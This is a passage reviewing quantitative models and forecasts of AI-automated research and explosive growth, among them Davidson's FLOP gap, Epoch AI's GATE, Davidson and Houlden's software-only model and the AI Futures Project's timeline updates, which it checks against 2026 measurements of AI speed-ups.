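Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI that could do all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 calculations, and training AI that could do 20% of them would take 10^32. He called this 10,000-fold difference the "effective FLOP gap" (a FLOP is one calculation). The evidence for its size was weak. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 100,000-fold. Comparisons of the brain sizes and abilities of humans and chimpanzees suggested about 100-fold. He considered anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible.

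### One turn of the loop

Suppose a larger training run raises the share of tasks that AI can do to 50%. People move to the other half, and research effort rises by a factor of two to eight, depending on how many AI workers there are. The upper limit of eight follows from Davidson's best guess of two-thirds for σ. Output in the rest of the economy rises for the same reason, though a shortage of machines and equipment limits the gain. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI labour with no extra machines would raise world output about sixfold.

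The additional research then improves software and chips. From historical data, Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative research spending produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency and about 5 doublings of computing power per dollar. One doubling of spending in both fields would therefore make software 2.4 times as efficient and computing power per dollar 32 times as high, which together raise effective compute 76-fold. That covers nearly half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The next training run can produce AI that automates more tasks, and the loop repeats.

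The chip part of this feedback is slow. Cumulative spending on chip research was growing by about 5% a year, so it took about 14 years to double. If automation quadrupled the annual effort, a doubling would still take more than four years.

In Davidson's model, investment also depends on economic growth, so if growth rises from 3% to 7% a year, spending on training grows four percentage points faster. He assumed that the world "wakes up" once AI can do about 6% of tasks. Spending on chip research then grows by 17% a year instead of 4%, and the share of the world's chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a limit. He called these investment rules "hacky" because nothing in the model explains why anyone would follow them.

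### The 2023 forecast

Davidson calculated the time from 20% to 100% automation in several ways:

| Version of the calculation | Years |
|---|---|
| Rough estimate, human investment only | 8 |
| Full model, human investment only | 12 |
| Full model with AI automation | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | 3 |

The simulations gave a shorter time partly because they excluded combinations of inputs that implied AI was already doing much more work in 2023 than it was. This removed many of the widest gaps. The middle 80% of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

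The median date for full automation was 2043, but it depended heavily on the training requirement, which nobody could measure. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 calculations, the date moved to 2033. He had also cautiously assumed that software efficiency was doubling only every two and a half years, and said that a faster rate could bring the date forward by two to five years. Tadepalli later estimated that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, which means it doubles every nine months. With that rate, the model would give a date earlier than 2043.

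If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap makes the transition slower but brings full automation sooner. AI that can do 20% of tasks then needs much less training, so it arrives earlier and has longer to help with the rest.

### Letting returns decide investment

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025) replaces Davidson's investment rules with an imaginary planner. The planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, chip research, software research and ordinary capital such as buildings, in whatever way gives people the most benefit from consumption over time. Expected gains from later automation therefore raise investment now.

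The software level, A, and computing power per dollar, H, each follow the Jones equation, with research spending in place of labour. Both growth rates fall towards zero as the technology approaches a ceiling.

The world's total effective compute, X, then changes at the rate

dX/dt = (growth rate of A) × X − d × X + N × H × A

where d is the share of chips lost each year to wear and obsolescence, about 30%, and N is investment in new chips. The first term multiplies all of X because better software improves every existing chip. Better hardware appears only in the last term because it affects only new purchases.

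Hardware progress takes effect more slowly than software progress because it improves only newly bought chips. Suppose a data centre loses 30% of its computing power each year, and its owner spends just enough to replace it. If software efficiency doubles, the data centre's effective compute doubles at once. If new chips instead provide twice the computing power for the same price, and the owner's spending stays the same, effective compute rises by 30% after one year and 51% after two.

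The planner uses some of X to train AI and the rest to run it. Training determines which tasks AI can do. Below some threshold, AI does only a starting share f of tasks. Above it,

automated share = f + (1 − f) × (tenfold increases in training since the threshold ÷ Δ)

where Δ (delta) is the size of the FLOP gap in tenfold steps. With f at 20% and a gap of 10,000-fold, each tenfold increase automates another 20% of tasks. Dividing the computing power used to run AI on a task by the amount one worker needs gives the number of "digital workers" on that task.

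Within an automated task, a digital worker replaces a person one for one. *GATE* always sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, below one, so the tasks left to people limit output. The user can let displaced workers move freely to other tasks or assume that they never work again. If AI does half the tasks and σ is 0.5, labour input can rise at most fourfold if displaced workers move to other tasks and twofold if they stop working. The model calculates output by combining this labour with machines and fixed resources such as land in a Cobb-Douglas function.

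### What the investment figures mean

Epoch AI reported that the model's optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. The figure is so high mainly because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would capture much of that value. In the simulations Epoch AI highlighted, the world reinvests more than a fifth of its output in AI and growth becomes explosive.

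The $25 trillion is what a planner with perfect foresight would spend, so it is a poor prediction of what companies will do. The planner knows how much computing power full automation will take and counts every benefit of research, including those that would go to a company's competitors. *GATE* acknowledges that this could substantially exaggerate growth and lets users reduce the returns to research that the planner sees.

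Users can also make the planner unsure whether automation will stall before AI can do every task, which usually delays investment. The true automation curve still reaches 100% of tasks in this version, so it tests the effects of investors' doubts but not the case where those doubts are correct.

*GATE* also omits some effects that would make growth faster. In the model, AI does not speed up science outside software and chips. Research money also buys the same output as any other spending, so AI can't automate AI research sooner than the rest of the economy. The feedback runs mainly through investment. Epoch AI says that omitting other science may make the results too conservative, but that including it would often produce hyperbolic growth, which implies unlimited future consumption and makes the planner's problem hard to solve.

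Like Davidson's model, *GATE* reduces AI progress to one number. Unlike Tadepalli's, it doesn't separate capability from efficiency. According to the paper, the thresholds could therefore arrive earlier or later than the model predicts. The paper also cites Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who found that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training runs above about 10^28 to 10^31 calculations. If so, reaching Davidson's 10^36 would require software at least 100,000 times as efficient as in 2020, however many chips the world produced.

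### How weak loops combine

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine the research and investment loops in one model. Progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. They call growth explosive if its rate keeps rising, and show that this happens when the combined strength of all the loops outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states the condition in terms of money, as a requirement that each dollar spent on running AI eventually return more than a dollar of output.

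Two loops that are each too weak alone can be strong enough together, as a small example shows. Suppose AI does all software and chip research, and r is 0.8 in both fields, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.75. AI labour is the software level multiplied by the computing power of the chips. For simplicity, chip improvements apply immediately to the whole stock of chips, and the first doubling takes a year in both fields.

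| What AI improves | 1st doubling (years) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 1 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.37 | 1.52 |
| Chips only | 1 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.37 | 1.52 |
| Both | 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

In the last row, software and chips each double in the time shown, so AI labour quadruples. Each doubling of cumulative research effort produces 0.8 of a doubling in software and 0.8 in chips, which makes 1.6 doublings of AI labour. Progress accelerates because this total is more than one. In this simple case the values of r add up, so progress would also accelerate with 0.6 for software and 0.5 for chips.

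By the same arithmetic, a little automation outside software can matter. Suppose AI does all software research but has a weight of only 5% in chip research and in the wider economy, using the Cobb-Douglas form. Doubling AI labour then raises chip research effort by 0.05 of a doubling. With Davidson's 2023 value of 5 for r in chips, this eventually raises computing power per dollar by 0.25 of a doubling. Output and spending on chips also rise by 0.05 of a doubling. The two effects together add 0.3 of a doubling in computing power, so r for software has to exceed only 0.7 instead of 1.

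In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. Tasks that AI can't yet do don't prevent a singularity if automation spreads fast enough, a condition similar to Tadepalli's on capability. But much can depend on the returns to chip research. In the example above, if r for chips were 2 instead of 5, the contribution from outside software would fall from 0.3 to 0.15. The historical figure comes from decades when chip makers were further from physical limits than they are now.

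Forethought earlier estimated the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself once AI has automated research. It gave about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, and thought acceleration even more likely with all three loops together. The estimate for chip production is probably highest because production depends least on new ideas.

### Fast loops and slow loops

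The loops most likely to sustain themselves are also the slowest. Software can improve within weeks or months, while a better chip design can take years to have its full effect. Expanding chip production takes even longer. According to *GATE*, a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to first output, and it needs specialised equipment whose makers also have to expand.

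Adding up the values of r ignores these delays. *GATE* represents them as a cost that rises faster than the square of the rate of expansion, so a planner who pays enough can still get more chips immediately. Epoch AI lists limits on electricity and chip manufacturing among the things later versions should model directly.

Davidson included a delay between chip research and new chips, but he assumed that companies start using AI as soon as it is good enough. One year before full automation, world output in his median results doubles every eight months, which he considered too fast. He expected shorter delays in AI research and chip making than elsewhere, because using AI there faces less regulation and doesn't depend on winning over wary customers. AI might also help build factories faster. To allow for the remaining delays, he lengthened his forecast by about 30%. But he also raised the chance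 of a transition in under a year by about ten percentage points, mostly because AI's abilities might jump suddenly.

Even if growth in the supply of chips can't accelerate explosively, it can keep software progress from fading. When r for software is below one, software eventually grows r ÷ (1 − r) times as fast as the stock of chips. If r is 0.8 and the stock of chips doubles once a year, software settles at four doublings a year. The next table uses the same λ and β as before, but the first doubling of software now takes a month. The table leaves out experiments and any ceiling on software.

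| Stock of chips | Software doublings after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 8 | 19 | 25 |
| Doubles every year | 9 | 30 | 51 |

Tadepalli holds computing power fixed because he thinks chips are unlikely to be part of the feedback loop over the short periods in which people expect a software intelligence explosion. On these numbers, this is reasonable for a one-year forecast, but over five years it would understate the improvement in software by a factor of more than 1,000.

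## How far software-only feedback could go

The stock of chips changes little within a few months, so a model that holds it fixed can still be useful for the first year after AI takes over research. Eth and Davidson asked whether progress would accelerate during that time. Davidson and Houlden, in a model Forethought published a few months later, estimated how much progress there would be before it died away. They gave about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

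The model starts when an AI company replaces each of its researchers with 30 AI systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. The numbers are arbitrary, but the model needs some definition of full automation, since replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI system would hardly change research labour. From then on, the company gets no more computing power and never pauses to check safety, assess legal risks or let people catch up with what the AI systems have found.

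### The four inputs

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| q, the returns to research after allowing for experiments | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p, the penalty for parallel labour after allowing for experiments | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Here q is a × r and p is a × λ, where a is labour's weight in research. Progress accelerates when q is above one. Davidson and Houlden set a at 0.5, so their median q of 1.2 corresponds to an r of 2.4. They estimate q by adjusting an estimate from image recognition, and they estimate the distance to the limits by comparing AI training with human learning. For p, they set λ at 0.6, though they say they know of no good evidence for that figure.

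The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves just after full automation than it did in 2020–2024. Davidson and Houlden compare several estimates:

| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Asking five AI researchers for the total | 10 |
| Asking the same researchers about each source of speed-up, then combining the answers | 28 |
| Asking researchers how much a cut in computing power would slow them down | 21 |
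| Calculating it from the Cobb-Douglas form | 15 |

The last estimate treats the number of researchers and their speed differently. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they duplicate each other's work. Having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, which is more because extra speed adds no duplicated work. Together, the two changes multiply the pace by about 15.

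Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, 8, because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements. The researchers' direct estimates for all AI progress ranged widely, from 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5. That average becomes 10 only on the assumption that software supplies half of progress.

### Turning software gains into years of progress

The model counts doublings of the software level, A, and converts them into years. Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency has doubled every eight or nine months. Davidson and Houlden shorten this to six months to include fine-tuning, scaffolding and similar improvements. More efficient training also produces more capable AI researchers, and they consider this gain about as large as the efficiency gain itself, so they halve the doubling time to three months. By their estimate, A has recently doubled four times a year.

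They also assume that software supplied half of recent AI progress and computing power the other half. With chips fixed, software has to supply all of it, so one year's worth of progress takes eight doublings of A, three years' worth takes 24, and ten years' worth takes 80.

Twenty-four doublings multiply A by 17 million but make training only about 4,000 times as efficient, because each doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings of A. For comparison, ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, and o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models, came three years after ChatGPT.

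The distance to the limits also has to be converted from years to doublings. At eight doublings a year, the median distance of 11 years is 88 doublings. A footnote in the paper uses four doublings a year, but that rate seems to refer to effective compute rather than A. If it referred to A, the most distant limit would be only 64 doublings away, and no simulation could reach the 80 doublings that ten years of progress require.

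### One simulation, step by step

The procedure is short:

1. Draw a value for each of the four inputs from its range.
2. Divide three months by the initial speed-up to get the length of the first doubling.
3. Double A, and add the length of that doubling to the time elapsed.
4. Multiply the length of the doubling by 2^(p × (1/q − 1)) to get the length of the next one.
5. Lower q by its starting value divided by the number of doublings between the starting point and the limit.
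6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until q reaches zero.
7. Convert the doublings into years of progress, and record whether any one-year period contained at least three years' worth, or ten.
8. Start again with new draws, and count how often each result occurs.

With the median inputs, the first doubling takes three months divided by 8, or 11.4 days. The exponent in step 4 is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1), which is −0.05, and 2^−0.05 is 0.966, so the second doubling takes 11.4 × 0.966, or 11.0 days. Meanwhile q falls by 1.2 ÷ 88, or 0.014, to 1.186. The exponent is now −0.047, so the third doubling takes 10.7 days. The table continues the calculation.

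| Doubling | q at the start | Length (days) | Days elapsed at the end | Years of progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 11.4 | 11 | 0.1 |
| 2nd | 1.19 | 11.0 | 22 | 0.25 |
| 3rd | 1.17 | 10.7 | 33 | 0.4 |
| 4th | 1.16 | 10.3 | 43 | 0.5 |
| 16th | 1.00 | 8.6 | 153 | 2 |
| 24th | 0.89 | 9.4 | 224 | 3 |
| 36th | 0.72 | 17.0 | 374 | 4.5 |

The company makes three years' worth of progress in a little over seven months and about 4.4 years' worth in the first year, but progress hardly accelerates. Software starts out improving 8 times as fast as in 2020–2024, peaks at 10.7 times after about five months, and is back to 8 times after nine months. Almost all of the gain comes from the initial jump in speed, and the feedback mainly keeps that jump from fading quickly. After nearly two and a half years and about six years' worth of progress, software is improving no faster than it did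 before automation.

GovAI's worked example, in which the pace rises tenfold in about 17 months, shows much faster acceleration because it holds r constant, omits limits on software and shortages of experiments, and uses a much higher λ.

### What the results depend on

At least three years of progress occurs within one year in 57% of the simulations and within four months in 41%. At least ten years of progress occurs within one year in 18% and within four months in 12%, so when ten years of progress fits into a year, it usually takes no more than four months. Simulations with a high q progress extremely fast until they approach the limit, while those with a low q never get close to it.

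The next table shows how many years of progress occur in the first year when one input at a time is changed from its median. With every input at its median, the figure is 4.4.

| Input changed | At its low value | At its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| q | 1.0 | 11 |
| Distance to the limits | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| p | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The result depends most on q. When q is 3.6, software reaches its limit in about eight months and makes nearly all of that progress in the first three. The lack of evidence for p hardly matters here.

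The chance of three years of progress comes mainly from the first two inputs. If q stayed at 1, software would keep improving at its initial pace, and the company would get three years of progress in a year whenever the initial speed-up was at least 6. In Davidson and Houlden's distribution, the chance of a speed-up that large is 60%.

Ten years is different because the limit has to be at least ten years away, which also has a 60% chance. The chance that q starts above one is 58%. Both conditions hold in about 35% of the simulations. The published figure is only 18% because q starts falling immediately, so progress usually slows long before software reaches its limit. One reader using the online version found that holding q constant until the limit raised the chance to 33%, and removing the limit raised it to about 60%.

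The result also depends on how doublings of A are converted into years of progress, which the simulations never vary. If software had supplied two-thirds of past progress instead of half, a year of AI progress would equal six doublings of A. The same 35 or so doublings would then count as 5.9 years instead of 4.4.

The practical effect of several years of progress is harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden use Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for a million-fold increase in effective compute, or about six years of progress. On that estimate, a company that started with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking at 30 times human speed, would end up with 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed. These researchers would also be much more capable, with a lead over the top human expert about three times that expert's lead over a median one.

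These results fall between the views of earlier writers. Davidson and Houlden cite Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that such an explosion would continue beyond a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who found it plausible that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks. They also compare their model with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario. By their rough conversion, its central forecast amounts to six years of progress in eight months and ten years in 13 months. Their model gives about a 20% chance of faster progress than that.

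### A precise answer from guessed inputs

Soon after the paper appeared, a critic argued that it had far more detail and apparent rigour than its evidence justified. For example, the paper estimates that a better algorithm could learn 3 to 30 times as efficiently as the human brain. The critic asked why the upper figure was not 300 or 3 million, since the known laws of physics barely restrict it. Much of the evidence for the initial speed-up came from asking a few laboratory employees to guess. The critic said that few readers would work through 40 pages, and that the rest would take the equations and simulations as a sign that the forecast's evidence was solid.

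Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it examines each input from several angles. Writing the assumptions down as numbers lets other people see them, change them and find out what follows. He said that without the simulations he would have a worse idea of what his own guesses implied. The paper calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and says "we don't put much faith in the specific numbers" it produces.

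He also accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that his range was probably too narrow. He had estimated the limits largely by asking people with relevant expertise to guess. He removed "exactly" from the paper's stated aim of evaluating "exactly how dramatic" an explosion would be.

The openness Davidson defends makes it possible to test how much the critic's main example matters. After another reader questioned the limits, Davidson raised the largest possible gain over human learning from 10^10 to 10^16. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points. The critic's objection is therefore much stronger against the 20% estimate for ten years of progress than against the 60% estimate for three. However, moderate changes to q or the initial speed-up could move the 60% estimate a long way.

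Other readers objected to measuring all software progress with one number, because extra copies of an AI may not make up for a lack of intelligence. Davidson replied that the model converts intelligence into copies and lets extra copies keep helping without limit. He considers both assumptions unrealistic but hopes they roughly cancel out.

The median inputs in his estimate imply that ten times the effective compute would produce AI researchers who make progress four times as fast. As a check, he calculated the figure separately from survey answers and got only 2.2 times, though he thought the true figure could be higher. If 2.2 were right and everything else in his estimate stayed in proportion, q would start at about 0.7, and progress would slow from the first day.

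More simulations can't settle questions like this. One reader of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* thought even the experiments it proposes would miss the main issue, and wanted to know what still stops AI from doing particular research tasks. The reader's examples were AI's need for large amounts of data, its difficulty with unfamiliar situations and its inability to keep learning on the job. Davidson and Houlden take full automation as their starting point, and evidence of how fast AI is overcoming these limits would help estimate when that might happen.

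### Growing computing power and a gradual start

An AI company would probably keep getting new chips during an intelligence explosion. Davidson's simplest estimate is that these chips would add half a year of progress to each year, since computing power has supplied half of past progress. But the new chips would also run more AI researchers and experiments, which would speed up software progress.

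If computing power triples over the year and λ is 0.6, research is 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year as it would be with fixed chips. In the median calculation, the first year would then contain about 42 doublings of A instead of 35, or 5.3 years of progress instead of 4.4. Larger training runs would add another half year, for a total of about 5.8. The total gain is useful, but smaller than the effect of a moderate change in q.

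Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which automation arrives gradually. AI speeds up software progress by 10% at first, and its contribution grows steadily for five years, while computing power rises about 4,000-fold and then stops growing. In another version, training runs must get shorter as progress speeds up.

| Version | 3 years of progress in 1 year | 3 years in 4 months | 10 years in 1 year | 10 years in 4 months |
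|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 57% | 41% | 18% | 12% |
| Shorter training runs needed | 57% | 41% | 19% | 14% |
| Gradual automation | 59% | 48% | 32% | 24% |

The need for shorter training runs makes little difference because it slows both the acceleration and the later slowdown. The rise from 18% to 32% in the last row reflects changed inputs, not the gradual start itself. Davidson and Houlden raised the median q from 1.2 to 1.7 and moved the limit three years further away, since this version starts earlier, when more improvements are still available. A gradual start alone should make the explosion smaller, because partly automated research uses up easy improvements in advance. Davidson says that with the original inputs, it does produce a slower explosion.

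By autumn 2026, automation had begun gradually. Cotra estimated that software progress at Anthropic was 2 to 3 times as fast as before, which already matches or exceeds the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range for full automation. If AI labour caused most of that speed-up, the low end, a factor of 2, now looks too low. If extra computing power for experiments caused much of it, the low end is still plausible, because their model assumes no extra computing power.

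The forecast also looks less dramatic when compared with the 2026 figures. "Three years of progress in one year" means three times the pace of the early 2020s, and METR found that Anthropic was already moving about twice as fast as it had in 2024 and most of 2025. If the pace in 2024 and most of 2025 was similar to that of the early 2020s, the median calculation's 4.4 years of progress in one year would be a little more than double Anthropic's speed in October 2026.

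## Forecasting when AI research is automated

Davidson and Houlden's model starts on the day AI takes over AI research. To predict that day, forecasters have to model the years before it, when AI does a growing share of the research and each improvement brings full automation closer. The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027.

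### The multipliers in AI 2027

*AI 2027* estimates how long people would take to get from one milestone to the next without AI, then divides that time by a progress multiplier that rises as AI improves. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives an example from the scenario. A fictional company, OpenBrain, needs one week to make the algorithmic progress that would take a week and a half without AI, so its progress multiplier is 1.5.

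A forecast like this depends heavily on how quickly the multiplier rises. Suppose a milestone is six years away at the human pace and the multiplier is now 1.1. If the multiplier rises smoothly to 5 by the time the company reaches it, the wait is 2.8 years. If the multiplier rises only to 2, the wait is 4.1 years. In April 2025 nobody had good measurements of the multiplier, so forecasters had to guess how it would change.

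The main criticism came from titotal, a physicist who blogs under a pseudonym. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* argued that a model should have a strong conceptual justification or a record of matching existing data before anyone bases decisions on it, and that the AI 2027 model had neither. It offered no alternative, because titotal thought precise yearly forecasts would only make people overconfident. The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that it had never told anyone to trust the model completely and that it also used other evidence. That is a reasonable defence of publishing the model, but it doesn't show that the model is conceptually justified or matches existing data.

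### The AI Futures Model, step by step

In December 2025 the group replaced its earlier forecasts with a single simulation of the whole loop, which it explains in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). One turn of the loop goes as follows:

1. The effective compute of the best AI system determines what share of coding tasks AI can do. AI and human programmers together supply the coding labour.
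2. Coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments the company can run.
3. *Research taste*, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how much each experiment is worth.
4. The combined value of the experiments is the research effort, which raises the software level through a version of the Jones equation.
5. The software level multiplied by training compute gives the new effective compute, which makes AI better at both coding and research taste.

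The first milestone, the *automated coder*, comes when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To estimate how much effective compute this takes, the group extended METR's time-horizon trend and guessed the time horizon an automated coder would need.

The share of coding that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that would level off at 105%, so AI reaches 100% at a finite level of capability. If it leveled off at exactly 100%, people would always remain better at some coding tasks, which the group considers unrealistic. The group's median σ between coding tasks is about one-third, so by the ceiling formula given earlier, automating 80% of coding could speed it up at most 11-fold.

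A shortage of compute for experiments then limits the research speedup from faster coding. The group's 90% range for the speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2-fold to about 200-fold, which includes most positions in the dispute about bottlenecks.

Research taste matters so much in this model because better taste produces more progress from the same chips. The second milestone is the *superhuman AI researcher*, a system that can do all the coding and has the taste of the best human researchers. A company would rather rely on such systems alone than on a team of the world's best researchers without AI.

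*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) estimates that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from an experiment as a median one. It also estimates how fast AI's research taste improves, with medians between 2.3 and 3 standard deviations of human ability per year of progress at the 2025 pace. If the top researcher is three standard deviations above the median, AI would need 12 to 16 months at that pace to get from median to top.

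Better taste could sustain an explosion even without more chips or further gains in coding. Suppose a year's worth of progress makes AI's taste four times as valuable. If it also makes further progress three times as hard, the next equal amount of progress takes nine months, and progress accelerates. If it makes further progress five times as hard, the next equal amount takes 15 months, and progress slows. The group's simulations range from a takeoff within months to a fizzle that ends only when more chips arrive.

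### Why the dates moved back

With median inputs, the predicted date for full coding automation moved from 2027 or 2028 in the group's previous model to 2032 in the new one. The group attributed the delay of three to five years mainly to better modelling of how much AI speeds up research before full automation, and less to new evidence about AI itself. The speed-ups in the new model were smaller. With Lifland's median settings, AI was making software research only about 1.1 times as fast at the end of 2025.

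The forecasters also disagreed. Lifland's simulations gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for data shortages and mistakes in the model. His final forecast gave a 10% chance of arrival before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2085. Another member of the AI Futures Project told a reader that his forecast had moved only from 2027 to 2029. He was eager to compare real data on early speed-ups with the model's predictions.

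METR (2026) warned in January that the new model is highly sensitive to how much faster than exponentially the time horizon grows, and that there is little data on this. There is a good argument that growth must eventually be faster than exponential, because a system that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon.

Suppose the horizon has to double ten times and the first doubling takes five months. The ten doublings take 4.2 years in total if each takes five months, 2.7 years if each takes 10% less time than the last, and 6.6 years if each takes 10% more. According to Kwa, changing this one input could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

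### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa tried to avoid the problem in February 2026 with a model that leaves out time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* describes it. The model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and took Kwa about 15 hours to build and write up. In the notation used so far, its equations are

dA/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^(a×λ) × C^((1−a)×λ) × A^(1−β)

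f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ (C × A))^v)

L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly f rises after that.

The first equation combines the Jones equation with the Cobb-Douglas form. L ÷ (1 − f) is the labour on each task left to people, which is 100 times its original level when AI can do 99% of the tasks. But Kwa gives labour a low weight, with *a* between 0.12 and 0.35 and λ between 0.8 and 1. At the midpoints of those ranges, 100 times the labour makes software progress only about 2.6 times as fast. Growth in computing power raises research output more than growth in labour does.

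The second equation calculates automation from effective compute. The table shows how much effective compute must grow when 1/v is at the low end, midpoint and high end of Kwa's range. The last column assumes that effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year, Kwa's starting rate (fivefold from software and 2.6-fold from chips).

| 1/v | Growth needed to go from 50% to 73% automation | Growth needed to go from 50% to 99% | Years from 50% to 99% |
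|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5-fold | 1,000-fold | 2.7 |
| 2.85 | 17-fold | 490,000-fold | 5.1 |
| 4.2 | 67-fold | 240 million-fold | 7.5 |

Kwa deliberately chose three conservative assumptions: σ between tasks is zero, AI gets ever closer to automating all research but never does so, and capability grows faster than exponentially only if its inputs do. He also left out superhuman research taste. One simplification has the opposite effect, because the Cobb-Douglas form sets no upper limit on what extra labour can achieve with the same chips.

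Even so, the median simulation passes 99% automation in late 2032. In most simulations, AI is between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high. Kwa therefore thinks existing trends would produce extremely powerful AI in the 2030s, even without any of the faster mechanisms in the AI Futures Model. In his view, any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

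Most of the inputs are educated guesses, and Kwa doubted that anyone could test the model on earlier years, because AI automated very little research before 2025. The uplift estimates from 2026 allow a first rough check. With the middle values, labour uplift in the model is 1.6 in January 2026, 2.5 about a year later and 10 around the start of 2029. Kwa estimated from Anthropic's code output that uplift was already 2.5 in the second quarter of 2026, which would make the model several months too slow. If Cotra's estimate of 10 for the autumn is right, the model is more than two years too slow.

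### The AI Futures forecasts through 2026

The AI Futures Project also compared actual progress with its *AI 2027* scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August, the group estimated the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's, depending on which measures it included.

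*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. The newest models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also cut the time horizon an automated coder would need (at 80% reliability) from three years to one. This second change removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at the new rate.

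In August the group added two ways to predict when the automated coder will arrive without using time horizons. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In its simplest version, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at regular intervals. Going from an uplift of 2 to 20 takes 4.2 doublings, because the excess grows from 1 to 19.

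Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2, that the doubling time was five months and that an automated coder would have an uplift of 20. The first row of the table uses these guesses, and each other row replaces one of them with a figure based on Anthropic's staff surveys.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
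| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |

Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from time horizons, revenue and uplift. The agreement struck him and made him somewhat more confident, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because he guessed the inputs for all three. The group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views.

The August version also simulates training runs, so software improvements take effect only after training. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. Overall, the forecast dates moved only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

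### METR's result as a test

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, was close to the test the group had wanted, because it estimated how much AI was speeding up progress at a leading company. The model predicts this speedup for each date. METR's figures imply that AI alone was speeding up progress there by a factor of about 1.7.

This was unlikely under the model. Even Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. When the group reproduced the trend of *AI 2027* with its model, the speedup did not reach 1.7 until about April 2027. On this measure, actual progress was well behind the scenario in August but five months ahead of it in November.

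The result also counts against the main change the group had made the previous December. The group had moved its dates back largely because it expected smaller speed-ups before full automation. If METR is right, those speed-ups were larger than expected, and the group had revised its estimate of them in the wrong direction.

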